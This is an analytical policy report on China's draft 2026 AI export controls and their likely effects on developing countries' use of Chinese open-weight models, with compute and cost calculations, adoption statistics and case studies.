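- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

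The size and ranking tests apply to four existing models as follows. The parameter counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 come from *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* ("Models keep getting bigger: how can Chinese computing power adapt?") in The Beijing News (2026), and the rest from Rong.

| Model | Parameters | Which test it meets | Are its weights public? | Rong's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Existing release not affected in practice |
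| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes, in its open version | Open version not affected in practice |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes | Existing release not affected in practice |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No | No exemption for published technology |

The limits would therefore cover several of China's best models, and only publication would exempt them. Most smaller models could be exported freely.

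The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Rong does not name a ranking, and models can do well on one leaderboard and badly on another. If officials counted use as well as test scores, the cheap Chinese models that dominate OpenRouter could qualify without being especially advanced. A new model also has no public rank before its release, so one whose weights are published on the first day might never meet the test. If the company instead sold API access for a month first, the model could reach the top ten and the company would then need a licence to publish the weights.

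The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever the models' size, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. "Core data" is China's legal term for data that bears on national security, the foundations of the economy and other vital public interests. "Important data" is a wider and less sensitive class.

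The data rule might matter more for poorer countries than the size limit. A small model that predicts floods or spots crop disease would fall far below both numerical limits, but it could still need a licence if its developer had trained it on Chinese survey or health records that officials class as important.

### Working out the compute test

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate how much computing a training run took. The usual approximation is

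training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition). It then does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models are made up of specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time, so a model with a trillion parameters may have 50 billion active.

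Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The training compute would be 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eleventh of the 10²⁶ limit. To reach the limit, the company would need about 556 billion active parameters with the same text, or about 333 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

The size test counts all of a model's parameters, active or not. If this company built its model with 2.5 trillion parameters in total and still used only 50 billion at a time, the model would be restricted for its size, even though it used only an eleventh of the permitted compute. Models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time will usually reach the 2-trillion-parameter limit well before the compute limit.

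The estimate leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. These stages can take a lot of computing, and neither Rong nor Stan explains whether they count.

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. According to The Beijing News, Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that clusters of 100,000 cards had become standard for training leading models of around 10 trillion parameters. Wang was introducing Huawei's own equipment, so he may have overstated how common such clusters are. Models of that size would be five times over the parameter limit. If the ministries don't raise the limits, much of the next generation of large Chinese models could need a licence.

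The US used the same figure of 10²⁶ in its AI diffusion framework but exempted models with published weights. China's draft would require a licence, though a simplified one, for the first publication of a restricted model. This weakens Yuyuan Tantian's claim that the Chinese draft is fairer, at least for countries mainly interested in open weights.

### Agents, chips and computing centres

The draft also covers AI agents. According to Rong, it would restrict any agent that meets one of several performance tests. An agent could qualify by breaking a job into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing among at least 200 outside tools, in each case with high accuracy. Rong expects that the rules could affect office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there. The draft would prohibit an agent built mainly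 for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work if it also met one of the performance tests.

The proposed licence requirement is in tension with China's July action plan, which promised to promote AI agents abroad. A customs office that wants to run an agent on its own computers to process import declarations might have to wait for its Chinese supplier to get a licence, but the supplier would not need one to provide the same agent as an online service.

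The chip rules would have less effect on foreign customers. Global Times reports that the draft would restrict design technologies for advanced AI chips and stacked flash memory. A data centre in Dakar could still buy finished Chinese chips and wouldn't need the design technologies to use them.

For computing clusters, the threshold is 10,000 accelerator cards. Rong gives the example of a Chinese company that supplies a complete computing centre of that size, including hardware and software, to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia. The company would need a licence, as would one that sold the source code of its cluster-management system. A single unit of the Ascend 960 system, which Huawei launched in September, scales to 4,096 cards. Even a fairly ambitious national centre could therefore stay below the limit, and few low-income countries will come near it soon.

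### What would need a licence

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to its answer published by Yicai. A user in Lagos could therefore send a question to a server in Hangzhou without restriction, because the model's weights stay in Hangzhou and only the answer leaves. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" local deployment on a user's device, such as a small model that runs on a phone.

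| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Light version on a phone or other device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| On the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
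| On a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The exemption for published technology depends on how officials understand "open source". The announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means. "Public domain" here means publicly available, since a developer that uses an MIT licence keeps its copyright. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leading models would not qualify under the strict sense of "open source". Rong treats published weights as enough, and this looser meaning will very probably apply, since Chinese officials use it themselves.

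The exemption covers only what a company has published. Anyone can install DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its unpublished training data and methods remain subject to the rules. A Chinese engineer who helps a foreign ministry fine-tune the model should not need a licence to use published techniques, but might need one to bring the company's unpublished methods.

A licence for a new open release would cover publication, not each recipient. Once released, the weights would count as published technology and be exempt from the controls for everyone, so the model could still become a public good in the economist's sense.

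According to Xinhua, the ministry says this procedure would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file. The ministry offers the same treatment to companies that do joint research with foreign partners or help write international standards. The extra help promised to WAICO members would apply to exports for training, shared technology and joint rule-making, but the ministry has not specified what the help would be.

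### Three users

The draft rules would not affect a clinic in Nairobi that summarises patient notes through a Chinese company's API. The company would not need an export licence, even for a model that meets all three tests, because the clinic would not receive the weights. The clinic would still depend on the company as much as before.

A health ministry in Lusaka that wants help writing leaflets might choose a model with 8 billion parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventieth of the limit. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model fills 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Under the draft, its developer could publish it without a licence unless it is in the global top ten or was trained on sensitive Chinese data. The ministry can already download the model, and the draft would not stop it from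 getting the next version.

A telecoms company in Accra has more reason to worry about the draft rules, because it wants to run a new, top-ranked Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters on its own servers rather than send customer records abroad. Whether it can do so depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the weights.

If the developer publishes the weights, it files for the simplified licence, and the telecoms company can download the model like anyone else. The company needs no permission from Beijing, then or later. If the developer keeps the weights private and sells the company a copy, the sale counts as overseas local deployment of restricted technology. The developer then has to apply for an export licence, which officials can refuse, and the company has to wait for their decision.

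The developer could instead offer to run the model on its own cloud in Africa, which would qualify for the simplified procedure. But the developer would then hold both the weights and the customer records, so the telecoms company wouldn't have the control it wanted. Alternatively, the telecoms company could settle for last year's model, whose weights are already public and which would probably be good enough for answering billing questions.

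### Who controls the copy

The draft rules would make exports easier when a Chinese company keeps control of the machines. The company could serve foreigners through an API without a licence and run its own computing centre abroad with a simplified licence. It would need to file a full application to put a restricted, unpublished model on a customer's servers. This makes sense for security, because a supplier that runs the model can watch for misuse and switch the model off.

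Local deployment is meant to protect customers from a supplier that can cut off their access, a risk that the loss of Fable in June showed clearly. Yet the draft would control local copies of the strongest models while leaving remote services unrestricted. Without its special treatment of open releases, the draft would almost directly contradict China's offer of open models to developing countries.

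That treatment greatly reduces the contradiction. The telecoms company in Accra would need permission for a private copy, but most organisations in poorer countries download public frontier models instead of buying private copies, or use a hosting service that has downloaded them. As long as companies want to publish and officials approve the filings promptly, these users would be delayed by a few days at most.

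Beijing has good reasons to keep the procedure simple. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China cannot accumulate computing hardware as the United States does, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. Open releases can also help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's. Webster says observers have predicted since January 2025 that Chinese developers would be forced to close their models, but the open releases have continued. If a ministry blocked them, China would lose one of its few ways to offset American chip controls.

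However, the simplified licence would not apply to prohibited technologies, which include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The ministries probably have specialised attack tools in mind, but any strong programming model can write some malicious code, and anyone who downloads its weights gets that ability. If officials decided that this ability made a general model a prohibited technology, its developer could not publish it at all.

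The draft would also slightly encourage companies to sell access to their models instead of publishing the weights. Moonshot could offer a restricted model to foreign API customers without any export paperwork, but it would have to file before releasing the weights. Filing would be little burden if the licence really is automatic, but it would give a start-up that already fears losing sales to other hosts one more reason to delay the release.

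### The first two registrations

The only evidence so far of how officials treat open releases comes from the temporary registration system. On 22 October, six days after the system began, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", in Stan's translation. That speed fits the ministry's promise that companies could export almost as soon as they filed.

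It is less clear what DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained by registering. DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* points out, so registration did not open foreign markets to it. The announcement requires exporters to give information before they export and does not mention approval. If that is all registration involves, the two companies notified the ministry and carried on. If they did receive "rights", officials may already be deciding who can publish, before the rules are final.

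Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the post. Stan's report also does not identify the models involved. Both companies are well known, and the state-affiliated account that presented them wanted to calm the industry, so their experience is a poor guide to how an unknown start-up would fare with a model that worried the security services. A refusal or a long wait would be more informative, but the company would have little reason to publicise it.

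No final list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so registration is still the only part of the new controls in force. If the ministries move as quickly as they did on the 2025 battery rules, the AI controls would take effect in spring 2027.

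## Whether developing countries use Chinese open models, and which ones

How much developing countries could lose under the proposed controls depends on what people there use now. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one working-age person in ten uses any generative AI. People who use Chinese AI probably know it mostly as a free chatbot on their phone, which the October draft would not restrict. Developers who download weights have often chosen models small enough to run on one or two graphics cards.

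### What Microsoft measured

The most complete comparison of AI use across countries comes from Microsoft, whose researchers estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. They start with anonymised activity records from Microsoft's products and adjust them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 147 economies and found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

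| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the following edition. The gap has kept growing while Chinese companies were giving away good models, though it might have grown faster without them.

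The figures for the countries Beijing addresses most often are below the "Global South" average. In early 2026 Microsoft put Nigeria at 10.1 percent, Kenya at 8.7 percent, and Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia below 8 percent, iAfrica reported. Thailand reached 13.4 percent in the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

Those figures cover all AI, not only Chinese AI. The best country data on a Chinese product are in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), where Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. US services face restrictions in several of DeepSeek's strongest markets, so many users there had little choice. Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

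Two to four times a low usage rate can still be a low rate. For example, if a fifth of Kenya's AI users used DeepSeek, they would make up less than 2% of working-age Kenyans.

The DeepSeek figures also seem to describe use of the company's chatbot rather than its open weights. The chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. In many places its popularity coincided with its being a default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026). A student in Dakar who uses the chatbot gets a free service, but none of the independence that Beijing says open models offer.

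Microsoft isn't neutral, since it sells AI and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek. Its researchers acknowledge its commercial interest in wide adoption, as Storyboard18 notes, but that interest doesn't obviously push the African numbers up or down. The method is a bigger problem, because it would probably miss, for example, a farmer who texts a local advice service that runs Qwen on a server in Kampala. No published study seems to have measured the use of Chinese open-weight models by country income group.

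### Why global counts reveal little about poor countries

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far in 2026. These are worldwide totals with no breakdown by country.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, while a ministry that downloads a model once can serve a million people with it. Even if someone published downloads by country, an African start-up that rents a server in Frankfurt would probably be counted under Germany.

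Counts of modified versions have similar problems. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the Hugging Face count of 151,448 quoted by Constellation Research. The two companies may be counting different things (Alibaba could be including other download sites), but Alibaba also has a cloud business to promote, which gives it a reason to prefer the larger figure. Hugging Face has an interest in showing that open models are thriving. Many of these derivatives are the same model compressed to fit smaller machines.

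The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of worldwide downloads from Hugging Face since the site began, and that none of the 25 most downloaded models is from 2026. Many of the models under 1 billion parameters do narrow jobs, such as sorting documents or powering a search box, and can't hold a conversation.

Adoption also varies among Chinese brands. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Qwen dominated adoption, DeepSeek had a smaller share, and use of open models from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax was "quite limited". Qwen comes in many small sizes, while Moonshot's Kimi, which gets more attention in Washington, is very large. Large Chinese models are far ahead in OpenRouter's traffic figures, but its customers are mostly programmers in richer countries.

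Stanford HAI has advised policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese models. For poor countries, that mostly means looking at individual projects.

### Cases in Africa and Southeast Asia

| Project | Model and size | Where it runs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, Uganda | Qwen 3; 14 and 32 billion parameters | Anyone can download and host it | Sunbird AI developed it; each host pays for its own server |
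| JibuDocs, Kenya | A Chinese open model, not named | Unspecified | The founder's business |
| Curacel, Nigeria | GLM alongside Western models | Unspecified | The company |
| Tanzania's national project | Start-ups may choose a Chinese or American base | In development in July 2026 | The government's ICT Commission leads it |
| Cameroon's civil-service pilot | A small model; base not named | An IBM mainframe | A government pilot |
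| Sailor, Singapore | Qwen; 0.5 to 20 billion parameters | Anyone can download and host it | A Singapore laboratory and university developed it |

The best-documented case is in Uganda. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Sunbird AI adapted Qwen 3 to the country's 40 or so languages. Much of the text they needed wasn't online, so they scanned out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. They also aligned Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse and extended their own collection of 25,000 translated sentences.

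The team scored translations into and out of English by how closely their letter sequences matched those in human translations. The larger Sunflower model scored highest in 24 of 31 languages. In one example, the team asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport. The smaller Sunflower model listed the steps, while ChatGPT answered as if the question were about the distance between two places. The developers chose that example and ran the tests themselves, but the weights are public, so others can check the results.

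The two models take up about 7 and 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a university could run either on a single good graphics card.

The team had also tried tools from Meta and Google, but Qwen understood Ugandan languages better, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI. The team later used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga says it chose Gemma because the model needs less computing power and can handle speech, while allAfrica attributes the choice to Sunflower's favourable answers about China's political system, and both explanations could be true.

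JibuDocs turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and upkeep, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Simons told the agency that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Xinhua is a state news agency and presumably chose Simons because his story suited it. RFI's report independently mentions Chinese models being used to digitise legal archives in Kenya, but doesn't confirm the sums.

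Xinhua reports that the Nigerian insurance-technology company Curacel found Chinese models comparable to Western ones, and cheaper, for high-volume work such as extracting data and sorting claims. RFI adds that Curacel still uses Western models for more complex or sensitive operations.

The two government projects that come up most often, in Tanzania and Cameroon, are weaker evidence. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who is developing Tanzania's project, told Semafor that "America leads the pack" and that China is "just catching up". His project may or may not end up using a Chinese base model. Cameroon's pilot shows that a small model can be enough for civil servants, but Semafor's account doesn't link it to China. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers have urged African governments to build on Chinese open models, which suggests that many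 governments have yet to do so.

Some developing countries are turning to American companies instead. Rwanda has an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into its government and schools, according to a Chinese summary of a Foreign Policy article from June. About 7 percent of Rwandans use AI.

The strongest statement in China's favour in the same article comes from Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan digital consultancy Qhala. She said that developers building models for African languages almost all choose DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. She is well placed to know, but this is one person's impression, not a survey. New York Times interviews in Kenya, Uganda and elsewhere support her impression. According to a summary by China's state broadcaster, most interviewees wanted a model that would run reliably on limited hardware rather than the most advanced one.

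### Rich users who get counted as proof

Semafor names Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco as users that seem less worried about building on Chinese AI. Either could pay for an alternative if Beijing stopped publishing large models, so they are weak evidence that the developing world has embraced Chinese models, though they are often cited as such. Singapore is one of the richest places in the world, and 64 percent of its working-age people use AI. Aramco can afford any computer that its suppliers' governments allow it to buy.

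Their choices show that well-funded engineers with other options consider Chinese models good, but not that a ministry in Lusaka could run one.

Singapore is more relevant as a supplier. Its SEA-LION project adapts open models to 11 Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, and has produced a version based on Qwen. Sailor, also from Singapore, covers Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao, and its smallest version, with half a billion parameters, is small enough for a cheap phone. A developer in Laos can use these models for free. Alibaba's researchers did something similar with SeaLLM, but they built it on Meta's Llama 2, so a Chinese company can also help the region by adapting an American model.

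Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are also giving poorer countries new choices as they expand the technology they offer.

### What a million queries would cost

A public service that answers a million questions a month would need 2 billion input tokens and 0.5 billion output tokens a month. This assumes that each question, together with the documents the model has to read, comes to 2,000 tokens, and each answer to 500.

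The Foreign Policy article gave output prices of about $3.40 per million tokens for Kimi, $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Suppose that each company charges a fifth as much for input, which is a common ratio. The monthly bill is then

500 × output price + 2,000 × (output price ÷ 5) = 900 × output price,

or $3,060 for Kimi, $22,500 for Claude and $27,000 for GPT-5.5. At the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5 in June, it would be $45,000. If Chinese companies charge relatively more for input, the gap narrows, but it would stay wide.

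A model run locally needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a month's work, a small model with 8 billion parameters, all of them active, needs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A large model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any token, needs 2.5 × 10²⁰.

A good consumer graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would take 222 hours to do the small model's work for the month. A month has about 176 office hours, so the service needs two cards if all the questions arrive in that time. The large model needs a server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips just to hold its 500 gigabytes of weights and leave some working memory. At 100 trillion operations a second per chip, that server would finish the month's work in 87 hours.

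The prices below are assumed round numbers. The small machine costs $10,000 and the large server $300,000, and both last four years. Including cooling, the small machine draws 1 kilowatt and the large server 10, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An engineer costs $3,000 a month, and the small model takes up half of one engineer's time.

| Option | Fees | Hardware | Power | Engineer | Monthly total |
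|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi through its API | $3,060 | – | – | – | $3,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through its API | $22,500 | – | – | – | $22,500 |
| GPT-5.5 through its API | $27,000 | – | – | – | $27,000 |
| Small model, run locally | – | $208 | $146 | $1,500 | about $1,850 |
| Large model, run locally | – | $6,250 | $1,460 | $3,000 | about $10,700 |

The small local model is the cheapest, and most of its cost is paying the engineer. It is also the least capable, so the comparison is fair only if the questions are simple enough for it to answer.

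The large local model costs about three and a half times as much as Kimi's API. The service would need about 3.5 million queries a month to break even, which the server could handle only if people also asked questions in the evenings and at weekends. A backup server would bring the total to about $18,400. Kimi K3 would need at least three servers just to hold its weights, which would cost roughly $26,000 a month, more than renting Claude.

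Beijing promises both low cost and independence. A ministry can have both with a small model, but with a large one it has to choose, unless it shares servers with other ministries or through a local cloud company. A hospital might still pay more for its own servers to keep its records in the building.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the $1 million saving at JibuDocs. If each of the million legal files had 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, Claude Opus 4.7 could read them all once for about $50,000. The saving may be real, but to reach $1 million Simons must have counted repeated processing, much longer files or years of customers' searches.

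Language also affects cost. If a question in Luganda breaks into twice as many tokens as the same question in English, the API bill doubles, while someone running the model on their own server with spare capacity pays almost nothing more.

### Electricity, connections, skills and text

Price is only one of the things that keep people from using AI. Microsoft's comparison gives the following figures for the basics:

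| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the rate of AI use by the rate of internet access gives a rough idea of how much access matters. About 31 percent of people online in the North use AI, compared with about 23 percent in the South, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. The estimate is rough because AI use is measured among working-age people and internet access among everyone. Misra and colleagues likewise found considerable unmet demand in poorer countries when they looked only at people with internet access. No model, open or closed, helps the third of people in the South who are offline, except perhaps a very small one already installed on their phones.

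A place can have access to electricity and still have power cuts. The large server in the example uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day and has to keep running during them. A clinic could keep the small machine running with solar panels and batteries.

Dependence on chip suppliers is harder to avoid. A company that hosts its own model no longer depends on an AI provider, but it does depend on whoever sells it hardware or cloud capacity, as RFI points out, and Huawei already has a solid network of data centres and cloud services in Africa. Chinese companies also offer African developers free computing time and hands-on engineering help, according to the state broadcaster's summary of the New York Times. Some of the developers said that American AI companies offer almost nothing of the kind locally. For a small team, help from an engineer may well matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

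A shortage of text makes models more expensive to train. Gitau estimates that training a model in African languages costs 3 to 30 times as much as in English. American companies have helped. Google has released WAXAL, an open collection of African speech data, and Meta's translation project covers more than 50 African languages, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). Chinese export rules do not apply to collections like these.

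### Evidence that anyone is better off

Studies of whether Chinese open models have raised incomes, improved health or helped children learn more are very hard to find. Success stories are plentiful, but most come from Chinese state media, and many are about other technology, such as the drones and water sensors on Cambodian shrimp farms. 羊川历 reports that this equipment tripled farmers' incomes. Testing that claim would require a comparison with similar farms that didn't get the equipment, over the same seasons and at the same shrimp prices, and the article doesn't mention one.

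The record of China's MAZU weather system is easier to check, though MAZU is not a language model that anyone can download. Xinhua reports that a July upgrade sharpened Djibouti's forecasts from a 9-kilometre to a 3-kilometre grid, with updates every six hours. If so, that is a real improvement for a country exposed to floods and heat.

The evidence from the open-model projects is about cost and capability. Sunflower translates languages that other systems handled badly, and Ugandan farmers can get weather updates and crop advice in more than 30 of them. Nobody seems to have published data on whether their harvests have improved. Curacel reports savings on routine work. The China Media Project, a research group usually critical of Beijing, calls cheap adaptation to local needs a "genuine benefit" of China's strategy. It also found that Sunflower attributed the high pay of Uganda's members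 of parliament to their hard work. It warned that such models could give governments more control over what people read in languages that global companies neglect.

It is reasonable to believe that Chinese open models have made some useful services possible in poor countries, but it is too early to say much about their effect on development.

### Which uses need which models

Most of the documented uses in Africa need only a small or medium-sized model. Translating a leaflet, answering a farmer's question from a fixed set of advice, finding a court record and sorting insurance claims are narrow tasks, and good local data can make up for a model's small size. Gitau calls the use of small models for particular fields, such as farming, health or teaching, "minimum viable intelligence". The larger Sunflower model has 32 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the size at which the October draft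 would start to restrict models.

The case is less clear for general assistants. South Korea's AI use jumped after OpenAI released models that were much better in Korean. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, and it sees the rise in use as an encouraging sign for neglected languages. But Korean has far more text online than Acholi, so Acholi speakers in Uganda can't count on the next big release to bring similar gains. Speakers of languages with a good deal of text, such as Swahili or Bengali, may do quite well by waiting for better large models, which they can use through an app.

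The strongest models matter most to programmers who compete with foreign firms, people who defend networks, and anyone whose work requires long chains of reasoning in which mistakes are serious. Such people work in Lagos and Dhaka as well as in Singapore. Few of them could afford to run a frontier model on their own machines, so most would use an API or a hosting company. Curacel already uses Western suppliers for its hardest work. If China withheld its best weights, a company like Curacel would mainly lose a cheaper alternative and some bargaining power.

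## Whether open releases have shrunk, and what a halt would cost

Chinese companies have kept publishing the weights of very large models since the July talks. Gradient Flow predicted in July that the first real sign of a change would be how the major Chinese laboratories released their next models. By early December, Alibaba had released one important model, Qwen4-Max, without its weights.

### Releases since July 2026

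| Model | Launch | Weights published | Licence | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July | Moonshot's own; larger hosting companies need an agreement | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August | By 8 September | Alibaba's own | 2.4 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | 28 August | Z.ai's own; the largest hosting companies must pass a review | Same base model as GLM-5.2 |
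| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | By 8 September | By 8 September | MIT | 320 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | 4 November | Moonshot's own | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | No | – | 2.4 trillion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test of the October draft because it is well over the proposed size limit and the registration duty was already in force. A week after the draft came out, Moonshot promised to release the weights, and it published them on the promised day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also reports that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips. The weights came 12 days after the launch, compared with 11 days for Kimi K3 and 14 for GLM-5.3, so the draft caused no visible delay.

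The July talks had no obvious effect either. Alibaba and Z.ai both took part, and within about two months they had published the weights of their flagship models. Alibaba became more open, because Qwen3.8-Max was the first of its Max models with public weights. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) called this "a rather surprising turn of events". It also lists new open models from Tencent, the social network Xiaohongshu and Ant. The smallest of Ant's new models has 7.9 billion parameters and would run on a laptop.

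The evidence covers only five months, and only seven weeks have passed since the draft. Companies had probably begun work on the summer's models before the talks, and some may have published quickly to get ahead of the final rules. If officials quietly persuaded a company to shelve a model, it would not appear in any list of releases. The evidence is enough to say that no sudden halt has happened, but a gradual tightening could look much the same at first.

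### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba does not seem to have given a reason. Its launch post did not mention publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. But the company plans to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports.

The timing is consistent with a state restriction. Alibaba launched the model a month after the draft, which would require a filing to publish weights of this size but not to sell API access. Officials could also have advised Alibaba privately.

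Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was more likely commercial, though. Every Max model before Qwen3.8 had been closed, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice. Moonshot had also just published a larger model, Kimi K3.1, under the same interim rules. On one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Alibaba's own charts show Kimi K3.1 scoring 67.2 and Qwen4-Max 48.5. A government that wanted to keep the strongest Chinese models in China would be unlikely to start with Qwen4-Max.

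Safety is also a weak explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba had removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills. Moonshot took a similar precaution and then published its model's weights.

Alibaba has an obvious commercial motive for withholding the model's weights. It redesigned the model to cut the cost of an average task in its own office-work test from $4.43 to $1.67. If it published the weights, rival cloud companies could offer their customers the same savings.

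Other companies are also under pressure to earn more. Z.ai and Moonshot, for example, can't justify their valuations by giving models away. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, so it was valued at about 620 times its annual sales. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by the time investors valued it at over $20 billion.

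### Tighter licences and higher prices

So far Moonshot and Z.ai have responded mainly by changing their licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and promised "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis, but replaced the MIT licence for GLM-5.3. Under the new licence, a company that hosts the model for others must pass Z.ai's security review if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion a year.

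Moonshot set a much lower limit for Kimi K3. The licence text in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) requires a hosting company to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The limit counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff is unaffected, but a national telecoms company, often the most likely local host in a poorer country, would easily exceed the limit and need Moonshot's consent to sell access. Beijing could tell Moonshot which foreign companies to sign with, without needing an export rule.

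American companies have instead moved toward more permissive licences. Brand and Lambert note that Google and Meta have adopted Apache 2.0, which is similar to the MIT licence, for their open models.

Prices at the top have risen too. The last section's public service, which answers a million questions a month, would have paid about $3,060 at the Kimi price that Foreign Policy quoted. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the same service would pay

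2,000 × $2 + 500 × $10 = $9,000.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same. Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 and $4.50, would come to $5,250, so the closed Chinese model is cheaper to rent than the open Kimi K3. Competition between hosts has not lowered Kimi K3's price much, since most of the seven companies that first offered it through OpenRouter charged exactly what Moonshot did.

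No one has reported that Beijing ordered any of this. China's offer of cheap, unrestricted models is becoming less generous for the most capable ones because the companies that make them need money.

### Publishing weights with fewer attack skills

Before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says the company's account of the change was frank and unusual for a model launch.

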